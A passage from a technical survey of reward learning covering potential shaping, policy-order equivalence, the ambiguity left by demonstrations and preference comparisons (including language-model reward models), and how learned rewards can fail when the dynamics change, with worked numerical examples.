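| Never move | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Returns from x do not change, because x has a potential of 0, and all returns from y fall by 2.

This freedom can also make a reward easier to understand. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, train a neural network to find a potential that makes a given reward function more readable. One useful choice is to set each state's potential to the highest return available from it, which in the example is 1.33 at x and 0.67 at y. Every move then has a reward of 0, while staying has a reward of −0.67 at x and −0.33 at y, so the best action is obvious without looking ahead. Klassen's slides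 mention this potential because it makes learning easy, and Ng, Harada and Russell found that even rough approximations can greatly reduce learning time. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically can therefore produce different agents if training stops early.

Potential shaping can change which behavior is best in a task that ends. If the example ended after one step, an agent starting at y would earn 0 under the original reward whatever it did, but under the shaped reward it would get −1 for staying and −2 for leaving. Discounting has not had time to shrink the last state's potential to near zero, so Jenner and Gleave require the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. This requirement also determines when it is safe to add a constant $c$ to every reward. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ is potential shaping with the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, so it is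 safe. But the bicycle task ends at the goal. Adding 2 points to every step would turn the 1-point penalty for riding into a 1-point gain, and the best policy would be never to reach the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing about the dynamics, a potential-shaping term is the only term they can add to any reward function without risking a change in the optimal policies. Designers usually know something about the dynamics, for instance that a robot in a maze cannot jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave showed that the converse often still holds with such knowledge. It holds if, wherever an agent might go to either of two next states, it might have a separate action for each.

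They also give a test for potential shaping that applies in environments where any two first steps can lead to a common state one step later, as in the two-state example. In these environments, a term is potential shaping exactly when all two-step routes between the same endpoints have the same return. The shaping term above gives 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the route from x to y via x, and 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the route via y. The original reward gives 0.5 for one route and 1 for the other, so no potential could produce it.

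### Three grades of sameness

Two reward functions can agree on which policies are optimal in one environment, on how all policies rank in one environment, or on how all policies rank in every environment. Each kind of agreement is stricter than the one before.

Two reward functions can count as the same if they have **the same optimal policies in one environment**. This is enough if the agent is certain to find the best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward function that preserve its optimal policies. Each state $s$ can be given any new value $\psi(s)$. The new rewards must then make the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted $\psi$ of the next state equal to $\psi(s)$ for every originally optimal action, and lower by any amount for every other action.

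Two reward functions with the same best policy can still rank the other policies very differently. In the two-state example, add a penalty of 3 for staying at y to the original reward. Always moving is still the best policy, with a return of 1.33 from x. But the return from x for going to y and staying there falls from 1 to −2, which puts it below never moving, whose return is still 0. An agent that uses the modified reward, cannot find the best policy and has to choose between these two would choose the wrong one. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies.

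**The same policy order in one environment.** Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions have the same policy order in an environment if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S'-redistribution turns one into the other. The shaping must use the environment's discount, and the redistribution must use its dynamics. The result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

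One direction is already established, because none of the three changes affects the ranking. A geometric picture in Skalse and Abate's later paper helps with the other. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible steps, of each step's reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that step. It is therefore a linear function of these counts, which depend only on the policy and the environment. If two linear functions rank all achievable counts the same way, they can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Scaling the reward accounts for the factor. The changes to a reward function that add the same constant (possibly zero) to every policy's return are exactly the combinations of shaping and S'-redistribution.

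The theorem also shows how little of a reward function affects the policy order. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a reward function consists of $|S||A||S|$ numbers, but only $|S|(|A|-1)$ dimensions remain after removing shaping and S'-redistribution. In the two-state example, this reduces 8 numbers to 2. One way to find these two numbers is to choose the potentials so that staying put always has reward 0, then read off the rewards for moving from x to y and from y to x. The original reward and its shaped version both give (1, 0), while the version with the penalty gives (−2, 6). Scaling multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so the policy order depends only on the pair's direction. Replacing each reward function with a standard representative in this way is called *canonicalisation*, and the distances in later sections build on it.

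**The same policy order in every environment.** S'-redistribution depends on the dynamics, so two reward functions that agree in one environment may not agree in another. If the robot gets a better cloth that always cleans the table, the reward function that gives 4 points for a failed wipe no longer gives any points for wiping a dirty table. When the table starts dirty, a robot that alternates between wiping and spilling then gets 0 points, the same as a robot that never wipes, even though the first robot does better under the true reward.

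Potential shaping and positive scaling do not depend on the dynamics, so it would be natural to guess that two reward functions agree in every environment exactly when they differ by these two changes alone. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample. In state $s_1$, action $a_1$ may lead back to $s_1$ or on to $s_2$. The two reward functions are:

| Result of taking $a_1$ in $s_1$ | $R_1$ | $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|
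| The agent stays in $s_1$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| The agent goes to $s_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Any other step | 0 | 0 |

Shaping and scaling cannot turn one reward function into the other. A shaping term is the same for every action, so if a second action from $s_1$ has reward 0 under both functions, the shaping term for these steps must be 0. Scaling alone would then have to halve one reward and double the other, which a single scale factor cannot do.

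Yet $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank policies identically in every environment. If $a_1$ leads from $s_1$ back to $s_1$ with probability $p$ and to $s_2$ with probability $q$, it earns $p + 0.5q$ on average under $R_1$ and $0.5p + q$ under $R_2$. These averages are either both positive or both zero. Nothing else earns a reward, so a policy's expected return is the average multiplied by the discounted number of times the agent is expected to take $a_1$ in $s_1$. Both reward functions therefore rank a policy higher the larger this number is, or rank all policies equally if the averages are zero. Suppose $s_1$ is a dirty table, $s_2$ is a clean one and $a_1$ is wiping. With the original cloth, the averages are 0.6 and 0.9. A different cloth would change them, but each policy's expected return under $R_2$ would still be the same positive multiple of its expected return under $R_1$.

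This doesn't contradict Ng, Harada and Russell's converse, which concerns terms that are safe to add to *every* reward function. The difference $R_2 - R_1$ is safe to add to $R_1$, but adding it to a reward of zero everywhere would change which policies are optimal.

The two reward functions do disagree about trajectories. A wipe that leaves the table dirty is worth more under $R_1$, and a wipe that cleans it is worth more under $R_2$. But in any single environment, a policy can choose to wipe and cannot choose the result, so the disagreement never affects the policy order. Skalse and Abate proved that if two reward functions must agree on all lotteries over trajectories from the same starting state, including lotteries that no policy could produce, then the functions can differ only by shaping and scaling. Their paper leaves open exactly when two reward functions give the same policy order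 in every environment.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Let $f(R)$ be the data, such as behaviour or answers to comparisons, that a person with reward function $R$ would produce. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues put two reward functions in the same group exactly when $f$ gives the same result for both, and they call this grouping the *invariance partition* of $f$. If the human model is correct, unlimited data show which group contains the true reward, but not which member of the group it is.

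A purpose has an invariance partition as well. Let $g(R)$ be whatever someone wants to work out from the learned reward, such as an optimal policy or a ranking of policies. Any reward function that gives the same $g$ as the true reward will do. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for this purpose when every reward function that fits the data gives the same result:

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

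Each group of the data must lie within one group of the purpose. A purpose's *ambiguity tolerance* is the amount of ambiguity it allows in this sense.

Suppose the data in the two-state example show only which policies are optimal. The original reward, its shaped version and the version with a penalty for staying at y all fit those data. This ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, because all three rewards have the same optimal policies, but it matters for ranking imperfect policies, because the penalty changes the ranking. Data that showed the whole policy order would rule out the penalty but not the shaping. That would be enough for ranking policies, but someone who read the learned reward to find out whether a person minds the agent leaving y could still be badly misled.

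Further processing of the data cannot remove ambiguity about the reward function. If two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, any statistic calculated from that behaviour is also the same for both. A proof that a data source is too ambiguous for some purpose therefore applies to everything derived from that source, so it can rule out many methods at once.

Prior knowledge can reduce ambiguity. If the true reward depends only on the current state and action, and the algorithm considers only reward functions of that kind, then no two candidates differ by S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate point out that a proof that ambiguity is harmless still holds for any subset of the reward functions, but a proof that it is harmful may not, because the subset may exclude the reward functions that caused the harm. Assuming that the reward has a restricted form helps only if the person's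 reward has that form, which is hard to establish for a real person.

The test is also pass-or-fail, so it doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Suppose an algorithm learns the original two-state reward almost perfectly but adds 0.01 points for moving from y to x. Under the original reward, an agent at y does equally well by never moving or by going to x and staying there. Under the learned reward, going to x and staying there is slightly better. This changes the order of the policies, so the learned reward fails the test for ranking policies. The original reward with its sign reversed fails it too. An agent that maximises the learned reward still moves at every step and loses no true reward, whereas an agent that maximises the reversed reward never moves from x to y and earns no true reward.

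## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal about a reward

Ambiguity about a reward function can be harmless, depending on how much of the function the data leave undetermined. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for the data that reward learning algorithms commonly use, assuming a correct model of the human, an unchanging environment and unlimited data. In the table, "perfect" comparisons come from a person who always picks the option with the higher return, and "noisy" ones come from a person who errs more often when the returns are close. An unreachable step is one that the agent can never take, wherever it starts.

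| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Enough to find a best policy? | Enough to find the policy order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | No |
| Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping, S'-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
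| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state, new rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, new rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | New rewards for impossible steps | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of clips or whole trajectories | At least positive scaling, and much more in some environments | Not always | Not always |
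| Perfect choices between lotteries over trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, positive scaling, new rewards for unreachable steps | Yes | Yes |

### Demonstrations

Perfect behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. In the two-state example, it can't reveal the 3-point penalty for staying at y, because moving at every step is best with or without the penalty.

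Skalse and colleagues assume here that the demonstrator takes each action that ties for best at least some of the time. If the demonstrator always breaks ties the same way, the unused actions look worse than they are. This error is mild when the goal is to find a good policy, because the learned reward still doesn't make any bad action optimal. A bigger limitation is that recordings of optimal behaviour cover only the states the demonstrator visits. For example, a film of a driver who never skids doesn't show how to recover from a skid. In unvisited states the reward can take any value, as long as the rewards for entering them are low enough to keep the demonstrated actions optimal.

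A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes, and makes costly ones less often. With a precision of $\beta = 1$, such a person moves 66 percent of the time at x and 58 percent of the time at y. If staying at y costs 3 points, they move 97 percent of the time at y, so the penalty now shows up in the data. From these frequencies the learner can calculate each action's *advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others:

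$$A^\star(s,a) = Q^\star(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q^\star(s,a') = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Without the penalty, staying at y has an advantage of $\ln(0.4174/0.5826) = -0.33$. The learner can use the advantages as the learned reward. On average over the next states, they equal the true reward after shaping with each state's highest available return as its potential, so they rank policies correctly. The calculation doesn't use the dynamics, but the advantages already contain the effects of the dynamics, so they are reliable only while the environment stays the same.

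A *maximum-causal-entropy* demonstrator, who trades reward for randomness, follows the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \tfrac{1}{\beta} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if the person always does the same thing in a state and highest if they choose all actions equally often. A Boltzmann-rational person rates each action as though they would act perfectly afterwards, while a maximum-causal-entropy person allows for their own later randomness. In the two-state example with $\beta = 1$, the maximum-causal-entropy person moves 67 percent of the time at x and 57 percent at y, so the two models are hard to tell apart there. The models differ more on a path along a cliff, where only someone who expects to stumble later has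 a reason to take a longer route.

Both models leave the same ambiguity. Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how often the person chooses each action.

### Returns, comparisons and gambles

Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from a trajectory's return. If the data contain the exact return of every whole trajectory, shaping leaves them unchanged only when every starting state has a potential of zero. The data therefore determine the reward of every step that can happen if the agent can start anywhere. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal only differences between returns, so shaping leaves them unchanged whenever all starting states have the same potential, even if it isn't zero. If the agent can start anywhere, such shaping adds the same constant to every reward. With enough answers, comparisons are almost as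 informative as a numerical score for every trajectory.

Noisy comparisons of clips reveal even more if the clips can have any length, as Skalse and colleagues allow, because a single step can then be compared with a clip that has no steps and therefore no reward. If a share $P$ of the answers favours the step, its reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. Labellers don't make this comparison in practice. They usually see two clips of equal length, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally, and their answers can't reveal the constant.

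Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that the constant matters in tasks that can end early. As with the bicycle, it can determine whether the agent heads for the goal or avoids it, and the comparisons don't reveal its value. In their experiments with such tasks, learning failed catastrophically until they added a workaround. They suspect this is partly why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

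Even perfect comparisons show only which trajectory is better, not by how much, and this may not be enough to choose between actions with random results. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action always earns 0 points, while a risky one is equally likely to win or to lose 10 points. If a win earns 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better choice. If a win earns 9, it is worth −0.5, so the safe action is better. In both cases, someone who compares the outcomes perfectly prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, so no number of these comparisons can show whether to take the risk.

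One remedy is to ask the person whether they would take the gamble. A single answer is enough for that gamble, and more questions of this kind can place all the outcomes on von Neumann and Morgenstern's numerical scale. But people's choices between gambles often don't follow expected return, as Skalse and Abate point out in discussing risk-sensitive behaviour.

### How mistakes carry information

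The other remedy is to use the person's mistakes. Suppose they choose between the outcomes of the risky and safe actions according to the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 0.1$. They choose the safe result over the loss 73.1 percent of the time. They choose the win over the safe result 75.0 percent of the time if the win is worth 11 points, and 71.1 percent of the time if it is worth 9. So if the learner finds that the person chooses the win over the safe result more reliably than the safe result over the loss, it can conclude that the win is bigger than the loss and the risk is worth taking.

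Mistakes reveal how strong a preference is only if they become rarer as the stakes rise. Someone who tosses a coin on 10 percent of questions, whatever the question, is wrong 5 percent of the time whether the stakes are high or low, so their answers reveal no more than a perfect judge's would. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise are not informative in the way the Boltzmann formula is.

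A very careful judge is also a problem, because the learner needs many more answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it needs about 4,000 answers to each question before the gap between 75.0 and 73.1 percent reaches two standard errors. With $\beta = 1$, the judge is wrong about the 11-point win 17 times in a million and about the loss 45 times in a million, and the learner needs roughly 300,000 answers to each question to reach the same threshold.

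Skalse and colleagues treat $\beta$ as known, but nobody knows it for a real person. This weakens the argument because choice probabilities depend only on $\beta$ multiplied by the return. A person with twice the reward and half the $\beta$ has exactly the same choice probabilities, and the same is true in both noisy models of demonstrations. If $\beta$ is unknown, noisy data therefore also can't distinguish a reward from a positive multiple of it. They still determine the order of policies and the ratios between differences in return, since neither depends on scale. The learner in the gambling example didn't need to know $\beta$.

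Comparisons between people are unreliable. If Ana prefers plan A 88 percent of the time and Ben prefers plan B 73 percent of the time, Ana may care twice as much as Ben, or she may care just as much but answer twice as precisely. The ratios are also unreliable if one person's precision varies with the question. Suppose a win adds 9 points and a loss subtracts 10, and the person judges wins with a precision of 0.1 but losses with a precision of 0.08. They get the win right 71 percent of the time and the loss 69 percent of the time, so the learner wrongly concludes that the gamble is worth taking.

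### Offsets and scales in language-model rewards

Developers of language models usually treat a whole answer as a single action. The reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and labellers compare answers to the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt changes both scores equally, so every Bradley-Terry probability stays the same. The zero level is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This offset is a case of potential shaping, with a separate potential for each prompt.

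It is harmless in the usual kind of training. Developers maximise the average score minus $\tau$ times a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the best policy for this objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\tau\big)}.$$

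An offset multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(c(x)/\tau)$, so it cancels. It also doesn't change which of several answers to one prompt scores highest.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score −1 and −4. A developer who withholds every answer that scores below zero will withhold both medical answers. But adding 5 to both medical scores fits the comparisons just as well, and the developer would then withhold neither. Similarly, average scores can be used to compare two models on the same prompts, but not to tell whether a model does better on medical questions than on cooking questions.

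Conventions can make the scores unique. Zeng and colleagues fix the score of one reference answer, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to add up to zero. Neither convention adds information about what people want. If the developer chose a different reference answer to the medical question, different answers might pass the filter.

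The scale of the scores does affect training. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, then with $\tau = 0.5$ the trained model gives the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time. Assuming that labellers are half as precise doubles the scores, which raises this to 98 percent. Developers can compensate by doubling $\tau$, but a single value of $\tau$ can't correct for labellers who are more precise about some prompts than others.

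Even for a single prompt, labellers' judgements determine the difference between two answers' scores only if a chain of comparisons connects the answers. If labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, both scores in one pair can shift by the same amount without contradicting any comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that in language-model training the items are typically unique combinations of prompt and answer, and that the classical results still limit what a reward model can learn. A neural network gives every answer a score, but where comparisons are missing, the score depends on how the network generalises from similar answers.

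Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what training produces if people's preferences aren't assumed to come from scores. The data fit the Bradley-Terry formula if and only if the odds multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If the odds don't multiply, training on unlimited data gives the scores whose predictions are closest to people's preferences on average over the pairs in the dataset, so the result depends on which pairs the developers chose.

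A good fit to the formula is not evidence that the scores measure what people want, because comparisons can fit it perfectly without anyone expressing a preference. Pukdee and colleagues also describe how this can happen. A developer draws the "preferred" answer from one source, such as a strong model, and independently draws the "rejected" answer from another, such as a weak model. The learned score for an answer then converges, up to an offset, to the natural logarithm of how many times as often the first source produces it as the second. An answer that the strong model gives four times as often as the weak one scores 1.39, regardless of what a reader would think of it.

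### A variance for each answer

Reward models that learn a distribution for each answer, like those of Siththaranjan and colleagues, bring in another ambiguity. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, analyse models in which the utility of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

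$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same factor changes nothing. This is the trade between reward and precision again. The Bradley-Terry formula avoids it by fixing the amount of noise in advance, but here the model has to learn the noise. Since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, the factor can even differ from prompt to prompt. The comparisons then can't show whether people disagree more about one prompt than about another.

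Fang and colleagues remove the ambiguity with two thresholds, or *anchors*, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, which one can think of as the borders between bad, normal and good. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that an answer's utility is above each threshold, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If an answer has an 84 percent chance of being above the lower threshold and a 31 percent chance of being above the upper one, then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -0.5$, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.67. Using the same two thresholds for every prompt also removes the offset.

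Fang and colleagues tested this method on four datasets in which people's preferences diverge, and it beat the alternatives they tried. But they took the anchor labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, because existing datasets rarely contain ratings of single answers. The learned means and variances are therefore only as meaningful as those models' scores. The formula also requires the utilities to be normally distributed, and two thresholds aren't enough to check that.

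Learning several objectives also adds ambiguity. In the model that Drago and colleagues use for incomparable options, a labeller's answer depends only on the total and the spread of the differences between the options' scores on each objective. The learned scores would therefore fit the answers equally well if speed and safety were swapped for every option, and someone has to work out afterwards which score is which.

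### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The results for comparisons all assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^\star(s_t) - Q^\star(s_t,a_t)\big], \qquad P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)\big)},$$

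where $V^\star(s)$ is the highest expected return available from state $s$. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, without discounting. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2 points, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are indifferent. Under the regret model, each step away costs 2 points, one for the step and one for undoing it. The regrets are 0 and 4, and the predicted share of people who prefer the clip that approaches the goal is 98 percent.

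Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, though it may rank other policies differently. This holds whether or not people make mistakes, and even if the learner doesn't know the discount. Clips made up entirely of optimal actions have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips together include every optimal action. In the gambling example, a person who judges by regret prefers taking the risk when a win is worth 11 points, even in a clip where the gamble loses.

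To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. A van earns 50 dollars for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and pays a small amount for each stretch of road. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The table gives each model's average cross-entropy loss on answers the researchers had held back, and the typical (geometric mean) probability this implies for the person's answer.

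| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicts people's preferences better, but neither model predicts them well. More direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip comes from comparisons where the difference in summed reward was held constant at −1 or −2. People still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to where it had started, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

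The regret model also produced nearly optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model when trained on 18 to 90 preferences. With about 180 or more, both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without them. But they had told the volunteers what everything in the game was worth. Judging by regret requires knowing which actions are best, and people may not know this in an unfamiliar task.

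Assuming that people judge by summed reward when they actually judge by regret can have mild consequences. A clip's regret is the negative sum of its actions' advantages, so the learner mistakes the advantages for rewards. With unlimited data and an environment that never ends or changes, treating advantages as rewards still ranks policies correctly. When labellers compare two complete answers to the same prompt, the summed-reward and regret models make identical predictions, because the best possible score for the prompt is the same for both answers and cancels.

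### Whether the ambiguity is mostly harmless

Skalse concludes that the ambiguity is mostly harmless in practice, because most of the common kinds of data determine the policy order. The theorems support this under his assumptions, so the fact that infinitely many reward functions fit the data is not in itself a reason to expect bad behaviour. Each assumption weakens the conclusion for real data, for a different reason.

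Unlimited data matter most when the learner relies on people's mistakes, because it must estimate how often people choose each option, which takes many answers about the same pair or very similar ones. In the gambling example, one simple choice required about 4,000 answers per question, while Christiano and colleagues trained agents with between 700 and 5,500 comparisons in total. Most decisions are easier than this one, where the alternatives differ by half a point. Additional signals of how strong each preference is, which *ResponseRank* uses, can help the learner make better use of limited data, although the scores still have an arbitrary offset.

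The assumption that the human model is correct matters even more. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational. Errors in the noise model matter particularly because the advantage of noisy data over perfect data comes from the exact relation between how much is at stake and how often the person makes mistakes. If the model gets that relation wrong, the learner can confidently infer the wrong sizes, as it did for the person who judged losses less precisely than wins, and more data would only make it more confident.

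A fixed environment is a realistic assumption for a robot that stays in one kitchen, but much less realistic for a system trained in simulation and then used elsewhere. Even in a fixed environment, the policy order is enough only for choosing policies. Skalse and Abate distinguish learning a reward to imitate someone from learning it to understand what they want, and say their work is mainly about the second.

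Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone, if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But they also found that, in a fixed environment, most of the usual kinds of data leave similar ambiguities.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

An algorithm that has to output one reward function needs some way to choose. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the demonstrated action better than the next best by a wide margin. Maximum-entropy methods look for the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations in chosen respects, such as a driver's average speed. This avoids attributing habits to the driver without evidence, but it selects a behaviour, which many reward functions can produce. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that these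 methods, like Christiano and colleagues' method, leave the final choice to the optimisation algorithm. The result can then depend on incidental details, such as where the optimisation started.

Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and give each a probability:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R),$$

where $P(R)$ is the probability before seeing the data $D$. If two reward functions predict the data equally well, their relative probability never changes, however much data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli's example of a speeding driver shows what this means. The driver is late and does 100 kilometres per hour where the limit is 50. Perhaps they always drive fast, or perhaps only when they are late. Someone who starts out 70 percent confident that the driver always speeds will still be 70 percent confident after a thousand hours of watching them drive late. Their average prediction for a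 day when the driver is on time is 85 kilometres per hour. The Bayesian method shows honestly that the question is open, but the answer comes from the prior.

Lazzati and Metelli do without a prior and minimise the worst possible error. Let $\mathcal{R}_F$ be the set of reward functions that fit, and let $d_g(r; r')$ be the error from using $r$ for purpose $g$ when $r'$ is the true reward. They choose

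$$r_{F,g} \in \arg\min_{r}\; \max_{r' \in \mathcal{R}_F} d_g(r; r').$$

For the driver, this gives a reward function that predicts 75 kilometres per hour. It can't be the true one, since neither explanation predicts that speed, but its prediction is off by at most 25. Picking either explanation risks an error of 50. If the error measure is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as an ordinary distance does, the method can at best halve the worst-case error, as it does here.

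When the purpose is to choose a policy, the gain can be larger. Suppose two reward functions fit the data about three routes. One gives 1 point each to routes A and B and nothing to C, and the other gives 1 point each to A and C and nothing to B. An agent that optimises the first might take route B, which is worthless if the second is true. A third reward function, which gives a point only to A, matches neither of them, but an agent that optimises it takes A and loses nothing whichever of the two is true. Lazzati and Metelli proved that choosing a reward function this way can reduce the worst-case loss from the largest possible value to zero.

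The best choice depends on the purpose, so someone who uses the same data to predict a driver and to plan a route may need two different rewards. This conflicts with one of the original attractions of reward learning, Ng and Russell's idea that a reward function is a compact description of a task that can be carried over to other uses. The method's worst-case error depends only on the data and the purpose, so a developer can calculate it in advance and collect more data if it is too high. But the calculation covers only the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}_F$, and if the human model is wrong, the true reward may not be among them.

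## Using a learned reward in a new environment

The results about harmless ambiguity assume that the agent uses the learned reward in the environment where the data came from. If engineers train a robot in a simulator whose floor is more slippery than the real one, a learned reward that ranks every policy correctly in the simulator can rank them wrongly on the real floor.

### How a harmless error becomes harmful

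Suppose an action leads to either of two next states with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 for each. A learned reward of 100 for the first state and −98 for the second also averages to 1. The two reward functions differ only in how they distribute reward across next states (S'-redistribution), so they rank all policies identically.

If the probability of the first state rises to 0.6, the true average is still 1, but the learned average becomes 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 98 = 20.8. If another action earns 5 points under both reward functions, the agent will now reject it and lose 4 points of true reward each time. If the probability falls to 0.4 instead, the learned average is −18.8, and the agent will avoid the original action even when the alternative earns nothing.

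Skalse and colleagues proved that errors of this kind can take any size. Let $\tau_1$ be the dynamics in training and $\tau_2$ the dynamics in use, and choose any number $L(s,a)$ for each state and action. For every reward function $R_1$ there is an $R_2$ that differs from it only by S'-redistribution under $\tau_1$, and for which

$$\sum_{s'} \tau_2(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s') = L(s,a) \quad \text{wherever } \tau_2(s,a) \neq \tau_1(s,a).$$

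So wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly may have any average at all. The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action, one for the average under each dynamics. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. In the example, they are

$$0.5\,r_1 + 0.5\,r_2 = 1, \qquad 0.6\,r_1 + 0.4\,r_2 = L,$$

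which give $r_1 = 5L - 4$ and $r_2 = 6 - 5L$. Setting $L = 20.8$ gives 100 and −98. Setting $L = -1$ gives −9 and 11, which turns a good action into a bad one.

The theorem applies to all the usual models of demonstrations, because S'-redistribution never changes what the demonstrator does. Noisy comparisons of clips determine more of the reward, because someone who sees both results of an action can judge each separately. Only the rewards for steps that were impossible in training remain undetermined.

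Skalse and Abate proved that if the dynamics of the new environment differ from those of the training environment for even one action in one state, two reward functions that fit the same demonstrations can have different optimal policies in the new environment. They illustrate this with a robot on a grid whose edges wrap around. In training the floor is slippery, so a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose the true reward is 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. A learned reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves, gives each action the same average reward on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, a robot maximizing the true reward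 goes right, but one maximizing the learned reward goes left.

Changing the discount also causes problems, this time through potential shaping. Suppose an agent can travel to its destination directly or via a stopover. With a discount of 0.9, adding 90 points for reaching the stopover and subtracting 100 for the next step leaves the detour's value unchanged, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a discount of 0.8, the same change makes the detour worth 10 points more. Scaling up both numbers can make this gain arbitrarily large. It is therefore risky to learn a reward from people who discount at one rate and give it to an agent that discounts at another.

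These are worst cases, and small changes in the dynamics do serious damage only if the learned reward is badly wrong about individual steps. With two possible next states, the learned average changes by the change in probability times the gap between the two rewards. If the probability in the first example rises only to 0.51, the average falls to −1 only if the rewards are −99 and 101. A learning method that favors small rewards would choose 1 and 1, which avoids the problem. But favoring small rewards is an assumption about the person that the training data can't confirm.

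### Restricting what the reward can depend on

If the reward may depend only on the current state and action, S'-redistribution is impossible and the theorem no longer applies. Potential shaping then causes a similar difficulty. A reward of this kind cannot include the potential of the next state itself, because the next state may be random, but it can include the average under the training dynamics:

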